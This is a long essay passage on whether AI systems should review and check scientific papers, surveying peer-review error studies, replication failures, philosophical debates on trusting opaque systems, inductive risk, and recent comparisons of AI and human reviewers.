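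Journals can hide authors' names, which removes the most obvious source of this bias if reviewers cannot guess who wrote the paper. Hiding names does less to improve the quality of reviews. In a 1990 trial with 127 manuscripts, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, editors gave reviews an average of 3.5 out of 5 when the names were hidden and 3.1 when they were not. Two larger trials found no such improvement, according to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*.

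Reviewers may also favour results that fit their own theories. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a psychology journal versions of one manuscript with identical methods but different results. They rated the methods more highly when the results supported the theory they held. This confirmation bias makes reviewers less likely to look for flaws in work whose conclusions they like. The suspicion that reviewers also prefer statistically significant results has less support. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (2026) reports an experiment in which significance made no difference to how academics and students in psychology rated a manuscript's quality.

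### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers who disagree about a paper's quality may still find its plain errors. The BMJ, a general medical journal, has tested this by planting errors in papers and counting how many its reviewers reported. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted, wrote eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Knowing the authors' names or having to sign their reports made no significant difference.

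*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test, in which 607 reviewers were given three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers were trained between papers, either in person or with a self-taught package, but the training had only a slight effect.

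Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, was a reviewer in a BMJ test with eight errors, and she objects to the count. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she says she listed three fatal flaws, told the journal the paper was probably beyond repair, and offered a fuller report. The journal never asked for it. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking, so the averages understate what reviewers can find.

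But this explains only some of the misses. Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and so had not stopped at a fatal flaw, found fewer errors than those who did recommend it. Fewer than 40 per cent of the first group noticed the biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients were assigned to treatments that can invalidate a whole trial. In another planted-error test, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68 per cent of reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Reviewers miss problems in real papers too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomised trials in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

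Limited memory and attention probably account for much of this. To notice that a conclusion claims more than a table supports, a reviewer has to keep in mind the conclusion, the table and the method that connects them, and people can hold only a few items in working memory. Time pressure makes it worse. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and more generous, and reviewers were less confident in them. *Structured AI Integration as Quality Control for Peer Review* (2026) also lists mood, fatigue and the order in which a reviewer reads papers as sources of variation.

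Specialists also have to learn more than they once did before they can check anything. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. The average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, which he attributes largely to longer training. Scientists have responded by specialising and working in bigger teams, so a paper may combine several specialisms when each referee knows only one.

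If three referees each found 30 per cent of a paper's errors and their misses were independent, together they would find 66 per cent. Kim and colleagues compared reports on 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and found that two human reviewers of the same paper raised similar points only 3.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that they look at different things. But those points included suggestions as well as errors, and in the BMJ tests some errors were easy for everyone to find and others were hard, so three real reviewers would probably find less than 66 per cent.

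### Individuals and crowds

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) found the same strengths and weaknesses when they compared people and language models at building theories, in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They thought it likely that models can process more information and are less attached to their own ideas, and that people think more differently from one another. They asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers, such as the share of women among the authors, go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to give a theory that explained their predictions. They scored the predictions against patterns in a large set of papers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, then showed participants the results and let them revise their theories.

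Single models mostly matched or beat single people. On combinations of features, with 78 possible pairs to choose from, the models averaged 0.400 for racial inequality and the people 0.128. For gender inequality, both were close to chance. Expert raters who did not know the source preferred the models' theories, which were longer and had more causal steps. But while more complex theories got higher ratings, complexity had no clear relation to accuracy. Asking judges whether they prefer human or AI reviews could likewise reward complexity rather than accuracy.

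The models also revised their theories 42 per cent more than people did after seeing the evidence, on Li and colleagues' measure, which looks like detachment. But people revised more when their predictions had been further off, whereas the size of the models' revisions was almost unrelated to how wrong they had been. A good checker changes a judgment in proportion to the evidence against it, and by that standard people did better. Li and colleagues directly measured only diversity, not emotional attachment or processing capacity. They note that their theorists had formed their views hours earlier, and that scientists who have spent careers on a theory would probably find it harder to give up.

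People had their clearest advantage as a group. When Li and colleagues combined everyone's predictions about single features and racial inequality, the human crowd scored 0.584 against the models' 0.475, although the average person did no better than the average model. The human crowd was not reliably ahead on the other three tasks, and the participants were forecasting patterns in data, which is only loosely related to checking someone else's paper. Still, in this case a group of people made up for its members' weaknesses.

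### What the community corrects, and when

Many defenders of human judges appeal to the scientific community rather than to individual scientists. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong. They think an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, which has developed ways to correct its members over decades. These include peer review, replication, adversarial collaboration (in which opponents design a test together) and loss of reputation for those who get things wrong.

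The planted errors tested only peer review, so the case also depends on how well the rest of the system catches mistakes. Several large projects have repeated published studies to see how many hold up. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, of which 97 per cent had originally reported statistically significant results. Only 36 per cent of the replications did, and their effects were on average half as large. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the same direction for 13. Timothy Errington led a project that repeated 50 cancer biology experiments from 23 influential papers. Where the original had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replication was 85 per cent smaller.

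A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, as the lithium conductor case shows, but chance and differences in procedure are unlikely to explain such large and consistent drops in effect size. A good share of the findings that referees approved in these fields were false or much exaggerated.

Correction is also slow, when it comes at all. The psychology papers were published in 2008, so readers had relied on them for about seven years before the replications appeared. Most papers never get such a test. Matthew Makel and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 1 per cent of articles in psychology journals were replications. Replicators also need the original scientists' help. Errington's team had planned to repeat 193 experiments and found that none of the original papers described its experiment fully enough to repeat it without asking the authors.

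Even clear errors can last for years. Grant Steen and colleagues (2013) studied 2,047 retracted articles and found an average of nearly three years between publication and retraction. In 2024, *Nature* retracted an influential paper on a protein linked to memory loss in mice over signs of manipulated images, 18 years after publishing it. Scientists also go on citing failed findings. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that after a finding failed to replicate, only 12 per cent of new citations mentioned the failure.

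The reply from Bisht and colleagues is therefore partly right. Scientists did find these problems, and replicating the studies took laboratories, money and people willing to antagonize their colleagues. There is even evidence that scientists collectively knew more than journal editors did. Before Camerer's team ran its replications, researchers bet on the results in a prediction market. They expected about 63 per cent to succeed, and 62 per cent did. The market odds were also generally lower for the studies that failed. Editors didn't have this information when they accepted the papers, because they had consulted only a few reviewers about each one, far fewer people than took part in the market.

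But a journal that used AI reviewers would still have rivals who repeat experiments, readers who write in with objections and editors who issue corrections. Science's overall record is a good reason to keep those people involved, but a much weaker reason to prefer human referees. Bisht and colleagues would answer that models from different companies tend to give similar answers, so their errors may be correlated.

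## Whether a more reliable AI checker would be enough

Suppose a journal has a model that judges claims correctly more often than its best referees in every field, and the editor has good evidence of this. People would then have lost their advantage in accuracy, but it wouldn't follow that they should give up the authority to accept claims. Some philosophers think proven reliability would be enough, since scientists already accept much that they cannot check. Others think science also needs people who can take responsibility for its claims, or who understand why those claims are true.

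### Believing what one cannot check

Epistemic dependence means relying on others for knowledge one cannot check oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) imagines that A has evidence for a claim, while B has none but has good reasons to believe that A does, such as A's training and research. Hardwig thinks B's belief in the claim is rational even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its merits or follow the argument. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, since nobody lives long enough to gather the evidence for more than a few of them. B may object to what A says, but only someone with A's expertise can tell whether the objection is good, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

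Scientists are often in B's position, even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and about 50 more collecting data. Five groups then went through millions of pictures, measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 involving the particles they were studying. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Hardwig thinks we can say either that each author knows the result "vicariously" or that the group knows it and no single member does.

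A defender of AI checking can extend Hardwig's argument to models. If a layperson may rely on a physicist whose reasoning they could never follow, they could apparently rely on a model with a better record. But Hardwig was writing about people, and some of his points are harder to apply to AI. He thinks a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who possesses the evidence. A model that has read the paper and run its code arguably does, though perhaps not in a form that any person could use. He also thinks a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, lies, or covers for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among equals, who can test one another's arguments and expose bad faith. If AI were better than every scientist, all scientists would be laypeople compared with it, and only other AI systems could examine its arguments as equals.

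The philosopher Thomas Grundmann goes further than Hardwig. He says that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop using our own reasoning as evidence for or against that belief. Hicks (2023), who quotes him in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, objects that this way of describing expertise fits too easily with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. A referee who followed Grundmann's rule would also stop weighing a paper's arguments once the model had given its verdict, and the journal would lose the one check that didn't come from the model. So even if deferring were the best policy for each referee, it might make the journal worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

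### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque system

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, thinks that the usual account of dependence in science works only between people. Her argument has five steps:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, so they have to trust them.
2. Trust is more than reliance. Someone who relies on a rope can only be disappointed when it breaks, but a colleague who fabricates data betrays the people who trusted her. It therefore makes sense to trust only those who can take responsibility for what they do.
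3. Scientists can use instruments they don't understand because someone else does understand them and answers for them. Similarly, when we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers.
4. Nobody can fully understand how many AI systems reach their results. The computations are too fast and complex for people to follow, and this applies to the developers too. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this essential epistemic opacity.
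5. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for such a system, and scientists who use its results depend on something that they cannot trust, with nobody behind it whom they could trust instead.

Koskinen calls AI highly useful and does not argue that scientists should stop using it, but she concludes that philosophers cannot yet explain why it is acceptable to depend on it in this way. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if tests, past successes and expert knowledge show that it consistently gives reliable results. Durán still defends this position in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). Koskinen agrees that this is how scientists use such systems, but objects that the proposal leaves out responsibility. One of her examples is a small, psychedelic patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers.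 When the patch appears in a photograph, the classifier reports a toaster, whatever else is there, and it is not entirely clear why. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler error.

Koskinen had simulations and image classifiers in mind, which give a result without an argument. An AI reviewer usually gives reasons. If it points out that a paper gives a resistance of 80 ohms in one place and 40 in another, anyone can check, and it doesn't matter how the model found the discrepancy. Koskinen makes a similar point about scientists, whose minds are also partly opaque. Colleagues accept a scientist's claim because of its public justification, however the scientist came up with it. Her worry is therefore less serious for criticisms than for bare verdicts. The most important bare verdict is a report that a paper contains no serious error, because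 it gives the editor nothing to look up and only the model's track record to go on.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it, provided they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. For example, parents may not know why their three-year-old son acts as he does, but the law commonly makes them liable for damage he causes. Researchers don't fully know what led them to their own conclusions either, so Peters thinks Koskinen's standard would make it impossible to trust scientists. Peters also worries that the standard would give developers an excuse when their products fail.

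The example of the child shows that people can owe compensation for things they don't understand. It doesn't give anyone a reason to believe what the child says, whereas the editor needs a reason to believe the model. The comparison with researchers is more serious. Koskinen answered that someone must be able to explain, on request, how they classified the data and what criteria they used in individual cases, and that a researcher who uses an opaque system cannot. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, compares this with how a neuroradiologist supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, by pointing to plaques on the scan and mentioning her training and record. Software can already highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, and developers can mask those parts to see whether its performance drops. Peters accepts that such explanations are imperfect. He suggests that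 trust comes in degrees, and that research using opaque AI may deserve somewhat less of it than research by people alone.

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) does not require anyone to understand the system. He requires compelling tests, run by trustworthy people, showing that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. His example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In a regular contest called CASP, the organisers ask entrants to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold2 came close to the accuracy of experiments on most of the proteins. A biologist who cannot follow its computations can still trust the people who ran the contest. Zakharova goes further, arguing that the predictions count as scientific knowledge, however opaque, because they are trustworthy and scientists have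 made them part of their collective work.

This seems a good account of AlphaFold2, and it answers part of Koskinen's argument, since there is someone to trust. But a good record on one task is weak evidence about another. Agarwal and McShan, in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*, point to potential weaknesses on proteins that are not rigid and globular. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for other purposes, and thinks AI tools for evaluating science are particularly prone to this misuse. For example, if a model has proved good at finding statistical mistakes, editors might start using it to decide which papers are important.

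A contest like CASP would also be difficult to run for scientific claims in general. The organisers would need a large set of claims that they had established as true or false without the AI, perhaps by replication. They could not measure a paper's importance the way a laboratory measures a protein's structure. They would also have to be competent to judge the results. If Ortmann is right, people could stop checking most claims themselves, but some people would have to stay good enough at checking to test the AI.

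### An oracle that gives no explanations

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) conclude that people should lead science even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research. They don't assume that AI acts on our values. They imagine an oracle that correctly answers any question. It can provide a vaccine, a proof or the structure of a protein, but it doesn't explain its answers, and we may be unable to work out the explanations ourselves. They think we should use the answers. But nobody would know why the vaccine worked, and if the oracle disappeared, nobody could carry on its work.

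They argue that this world lacks what they call durable collective human understanding, which science exists to provide. A community has it when its members can explain, challenge and, if necessary, reject scientific claims, and keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system. As with Hardwig's physicists, no individual has to understand everything, but the members have to understand it between them and teach the next generation.

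Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about this. One is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in an interview quoted by the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), comparing AI tools to a helicopter that takes you straight to the site, so that "you miss all the benefits of the journey itself". This is a good reason for people to go on doing science, but it has little to do with who should decide what a journal accepts.

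The instrumental reason is that people who understand something can anticipate its failures and correct them. An AI system that has been accurate so far may not be accurate in a new area, and may not pursue our ends. To find out, we need a check that does not rely wholly on AI. Under Heidari and Mohseni's assumption, the people checking would be less accurate than the system, but they would still be useful if they made different mistakes. But experiments also provide an independent check, and they require much less understanding. A trial could show that the oracle's vaccine had stopped working even if nobody knew how it had worked. Understanding helps most in situations that nobody has tested yet, such as when a new variant of the virus appears.

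Heidari and Mohseni's remaining reason for keeping the direction of science in human hands is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest or correct what they don't understand. People who share this political value could still disagree about how much of science it covers. Voters already decide on vaccine policy without understanding immunology. Perhaps they need only a few experts they can question, in which case a society could hand over much of its checking to AI and still govern itself.

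### What people would still check

From these reasons, Heidari and Mohseni derive a test with two parts. Scientists may delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so. In addition, accountable people must keep the judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research, and for checking they arrive at this division of work:

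| Task | What AI may do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Validation (the authors' own check that their results reproduce) | Run the checks; find and fix errors | Understand the work, and any correction that affects the results |
| Peer review | Openly check statistics, code, references and the journal's requirements | Evaluate the central argument; a reviewer whom the editor knows by name answers for the recommendation |
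| Criticism after publication | Nothing specified | Write it |
| Independent replication | Carry it out | Replicate some work by hand, as training |

Early-career researchers would find and fix their own errors until they could do it competently. For everyone else, AI could correct a mislabelled axis without discussion. If a correction changed the reported conductivity of a new battery material, the researchers would have to understand what had gone wrong to defend their claim.

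Most defenders of peer review see it mainly as a way to catch errors and weak work. Heidari and Mohseni treat it as a test of whether other people can understand a contribution and whether it matters to them. A reviewer who cannot follow a paper has therefore learned something its authors need to know, even if an AI reviewer followed it easily. But this does not explain why AI should do only mechanical checks. If a model found a mistake in the central argument, a human reviewer could study the criticism, decide whether it was right and take responsibility for it, and would understand the paper better as a result. The same is true of criticism after publication. Heidari and Mohseni describe their recommendations as defaults that each field can adapt, so they could probably accept AI doing more than mechanical checks, which their own test seems to allow.

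Their account of how they wrote the paper suggests how much else the test allows. Heidari wrote the first draft without AI, but the wording of the test began as suggestions from Claude, Anthropic's model, which also drafted several passages from points she supplied. ChatGPT reviewed the full manuscript, and she revised it in response.

The paper's most useful idea may be its distinction between verified and understood findings. A verified finding has passed checks of its correctness that the scientific community accepts, such as replication or computer checking of a proof, whether or not anyone understands why it holds. An understood finding is a verified finding that scientists can also explain, defend and contest. Suppose an AI system proposes a new lithium conductor and several laboratories confirm the predicted conductivity. The finding is then verified, and a company can build a battery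 with the material. If nobody can explain why the ions move so easily, the finding is not yet understood, and researchers have little to go on when predicting which similar materials would work.

A more reliable checker would therefore be enough to verify findings, but however accurate it was, it could not make people understand them, because understanding depends on what people can explain. If AI produces results faster than people can study them, the share that people understand will fall. Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and that authors disclose when their arguments rely on one that nobody can explain. Funders would pay people to explain such results, starting with those whose failure would do serious harm or on which many others depend. Authors might exaggerate how well they understood a result, but colleagues could find out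 by asking them to explain it.

### Lives, experts and elections

The most pressing objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner, patients could die while people tried to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni have a good answer for treatments that already exist. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. A treatment that succeeds in trials could therefore reach patients with the label "verified" while scientists worked on the explanation. For extreme cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an "urgent-need track", on which AI could carry out and interpret the research without anyone understanding it first. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree through a democratic process. Researchers would also have to disclose the decision and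 give the results priority for later study.

The answer is weaker for undiscovered treatments. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones, but say their three reasons justify the cost. Someone waiting for a drug may reasonably disagree, especially with the claim that understanding is valuable for its own sake. The urgent-need track wouldn't help much either, because it covers exceptional stakes, and common diseases kill people steadily without any single year looking like an emergency.

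Hardwig's argument supports another objection, that science has always depended on trust in other people's understanding. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when we rely on a human expert, someone in the community understands the claim and can be questioned about it. If no person understands an AI's output, there is no such person to question. Hardwig's 99 physicists show that this difference is real, because somebody could explain each part of their experiment. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, also rejects the comparison, arguing that relying on deep learning is unlike relying on either an instrument or an expert. But Heidari and Mohseni allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so Ortmann could accept their point about understanding and reply that knowledge is all a journal needs. Their disagreement is about the aims of science, and evidence about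 AI would not settle it.

If understanding has to exist somewhere in the community, AI systems might join the community and hold it themselves, a possibility Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out. Communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and they have changed their minds before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide how to share the direction of science with them. But if only machines understood the science, people would still be unable to explain or contest what they were acting on. This is a convincing point about power, but it does not show that science should aim at human understanding, because Heidari and Mohseni build "human" into their definition of the aim. Someone who thinks that any mind's grasp of the world is valuable will not accept that definition. The dispute would also matter less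 if AI systems were good teachers, since people could then learn what the systems knew.

The last objection is that a perfect AI would know our values and could choose research questions better than we do. Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise but compare choosing research questions to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and choose. The analogy works well for large decisions about what science should pursue, at least for anyone who thinks that fair procedures matter as well as good results. However, scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so the alternative to the AI is an unelected committee. Heidari and Mohseni answer that this is a reason to make the deliberation more inclusive. Until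 that happens, an AI that accurately reported what the public wanted might be more democratic than the committee.

People can delegate routine choices, as legislatures do. Deciding whether to accept one paper on battery materials looks routine, so the election analogy gives little reason for humans to make that decision themselves. But accepting a claim can involve value judgments even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

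### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers use *inductive risk* to mean the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, uses this risk to explain why the claim that a drug is not lethal needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes two institutions that try to avoid opposite errors. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, to miss as few real ones as possible. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

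A little arithmetic shows how the cost of error determines the amount of evidence required. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a new solid conductor stays stable against lithium metal. A university laboratory is deciding whether to build its next project on the material, and a carmaker is deciding whether to put it into production.

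| | Laboratory | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting if false | €20,000 of wasted work | €90 million for a recall |
| Cost of rejecting if true | €80,000 for a lost head start | €10 million for a delay |
| Probability needed to accept | 20% | 90% |
| Expected cost of accepting at 70% | €6,000 | €27 million |
| Expected cost of rejecting at 70% | €56,000 | €7 million |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

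They have the same evidence and both decide correctly. Suppose an independent laboratory then runs a test that stable materials pass 90 per cent of the time and unstable ones 20 per cent of the time. If the material passes, the probability that it is stable rises from 70 per cent to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 91 per cent, and the carmaker should accept the claim too.

An AI checker that only said "accept" or "reject" would therefore be wrong for one of them, however accurate it was. But an AI that knew the costs could easily apply the formula and give each reader a separate verdict, which no journal editor does. It would need good probabilities as well as good verdicts, so about 70 per cent of the claims it rated 70 per cent likely would have to be true. A model could usually be right about which claims are true and still be badly overconfident, which would harm the carmaker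 most.

The formula also oversimplifies the problem because it includes the consequences of errors only at the end. Douglas shows that they matter earlier, when scientists turn observations into data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about cancer rates. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy makes it look safer and may lead to weak regulation. An industry-sponsored rereading in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

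In principle, AI might be better than people at taking into account how serious different errors are. A model that knew how serious each kind of error was could consider this for every slide. It could also read the whole set twice, once to avoid missing tumours and once to avoid false alarms, and report how much its conclusion depended on which error it was trying to avoid. A pathologist would find this harder because they would remember the first reading. Researchers could test the model by giving it the same paper or slides several times, changing how serious each kind of error would be, and seeing whether its judgments changed by the right amount.

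A checker that reported only probabilities would not avoid the problem, since someone would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough to state one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends a stronger version of it for scientists who advise governments. With an AI checker, the users face the problem, because they have to decide whether they have tested the system well enough to act on its figure of 70 per cent. The carmaker should want more testing than the laboratory. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The epistemic cost of opacity*, make the related argument that when the stakes in medicine are high, opacity undermines a doctor's ability to gain knowledge from an AI system, even a reliable one.

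Someone also has to decide which costs to count. The carmaker's €90 million covers a recall, but not injuries to passengers if a battery catches fire. If those injuries cost another €300 million, wrongly accepting the claim would cost €390 million. The probability needed to accept it would then rise from 90 to 97.5 per cent, and the additional test would no longer be enough. An AI could calculate either threshold, and might even predict which one most people would prefer. But the choice between them determines how much risk passengers bear for the carmaker's benefit, so by the reasoning of the election analogy, passengers should have a say in it.

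## Who finds more errors in scientific papers

Several teams have compared AI reviewers with human ones, and AI has done better in most of the recent comparisons. These comparisons measured quite different things, such as the share of planted errors a reviewer finds or which of two reviews an editor prefers.

### Planted errors

The most direct comparison repeats a 2008 BMJ test in which 607 reviewers read papers with errors written into them. In October 2026 Ruslan Rust, of the University of Southern California, and his colleagues gave the same papers to 15 language models. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent of the errors and the weakest found more than half, compared with 27 per cent for the human reviewers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found 66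 to 89 per cent. The average time to review a paper ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

The 2008 study is public, so descriptions of its errors might have been in the models' training data. Rust's team therefore added 58 clinical trials from 2026 containing the same 14 types of error, and detection on this second set reached 99 per cent. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, adds that two Claude models marked every review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. The winning model came from the same company as the markers, but a fixed key leaves little room for bias.

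The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, since a BMJ reviewer who had found a reason to reject a paper could stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that a language model won't stop looking. The models also had the benefit of current guidelines for clinical trials, some of which did not exist in 2008. But stopping early can't explain the whole gap. Even if reviewers reported only half of the errors they noticed, they would have noticed 54 per cent, about the same as the weakest of the 15 models.

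A detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer could score well by listing every conceivable fault. The planted errors were also of well-known kinds, such as biased randomisation. Gomenyuk, a medical journalist, rightly points out that an error in an article doesn't mean that the study itself was badly wrong. But Gomenyuk's view that models should for now serve as something like a spelling checker understates the result, since no spelling checker can tell that a trial assigned its patients in a biased way.

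The organisers of AAAI-26 also tested their conference's AI reviewer on planted errors. The system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), checked each paper in five stages for problems in its story (how the paper defines its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each.

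They tested it by having one language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference and another judge whether each review had identified the error. They compared the system with a single prompt for the same task.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
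| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

No people took this test, so it shows only that some AI reviewers are much better than others. The system was weakest on significance. The stage that looked for problems of significance found 53 per cent of them, but the final review left some of those out, which explains part of the weakness.

### Judging one criticism at a time

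Tests with planted errors don't measure how often a reviewer criticizes something that isn't wrong. Someone has to check the criticisms, and Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to do this. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, for which both the referees' reports and the pre-review manuscript were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed these manuscripts. The models could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's pages, which contained the final papers and their reviews. Kim and colleagues split all the human and AI reviews into single criticisms, and the scientists, each a specialist in the paper's subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of them.

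The scientist first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the paper had the problem and the reviewer had stated it clearly. Correct criticisms were then rated for significance, scoring 2 if they would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if they concerned a small matter such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left them out. If a criticism scored at least 1, the scientist decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A fully useful criticism (Kim and colleagues call it "fully positive") was correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, usually from three, so the models were compared with the best of a small panel.

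| | Best human | Worst human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Average significance (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Enough evidence | 92.2% | 89.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| Fully useful | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in thirteen of the best human reviewer's. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms mattered more, and a larger share of them were fully useful. On that measure, the other two models were roughly level with the best human reviewer, and all three models did much better than the worst human reviewer.

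Comparing reviewers by their share of useful criticisms favours the models in one respect. The models were limited to five criticisms per paper, which encourages a reviewer to leave out weaker points. People had no limit, and a person who lists typos after the serious problems lowers their own average. Kim and colleagues instead consider the limit a stricter bar for AI. In total, the best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 fully useful ratings and GPT-5.2's received 259, so an author willing to read a long report would probably have got more out of the best human one. The limit may also have held the models back. In a later test, GPT-5.4 made 27 per cent of people's useful points with a limit of five and 42 per cent with a limit of fifteen, and an AI judge still rated about 95 per cent of its criticisms fully useful.

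The scientists' ratings were not very consistent. A second scientist rated 27 of the papers, and the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86 per cent of the time and on its significance 60 per cent of the time. Because they called most criticisms correct, they would have agreed on correctness about 80 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.28. Averages over hundreds of criticisms are steadier than single ratings, but GPT-5.2's shortfall in correctness was only just statistically significant. The scientists could also probably tell which reviews came from AI, because the AI reviews had a distinctive format and the closing questionnaire asked how they compared with the human ones. When asked about whole reviews, the scientists thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer 49 per cent of the time, and the other models about 30 per cent.

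### What the models got wrong

The scientists also wrote 260 comments describing weaknesses of the AI reviewers, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN, the European laboratory, for not including enough about its analysis for outsiders to reproduce it. The specialist agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to release them. In another 46 comments, scientists objected to demands they considered too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

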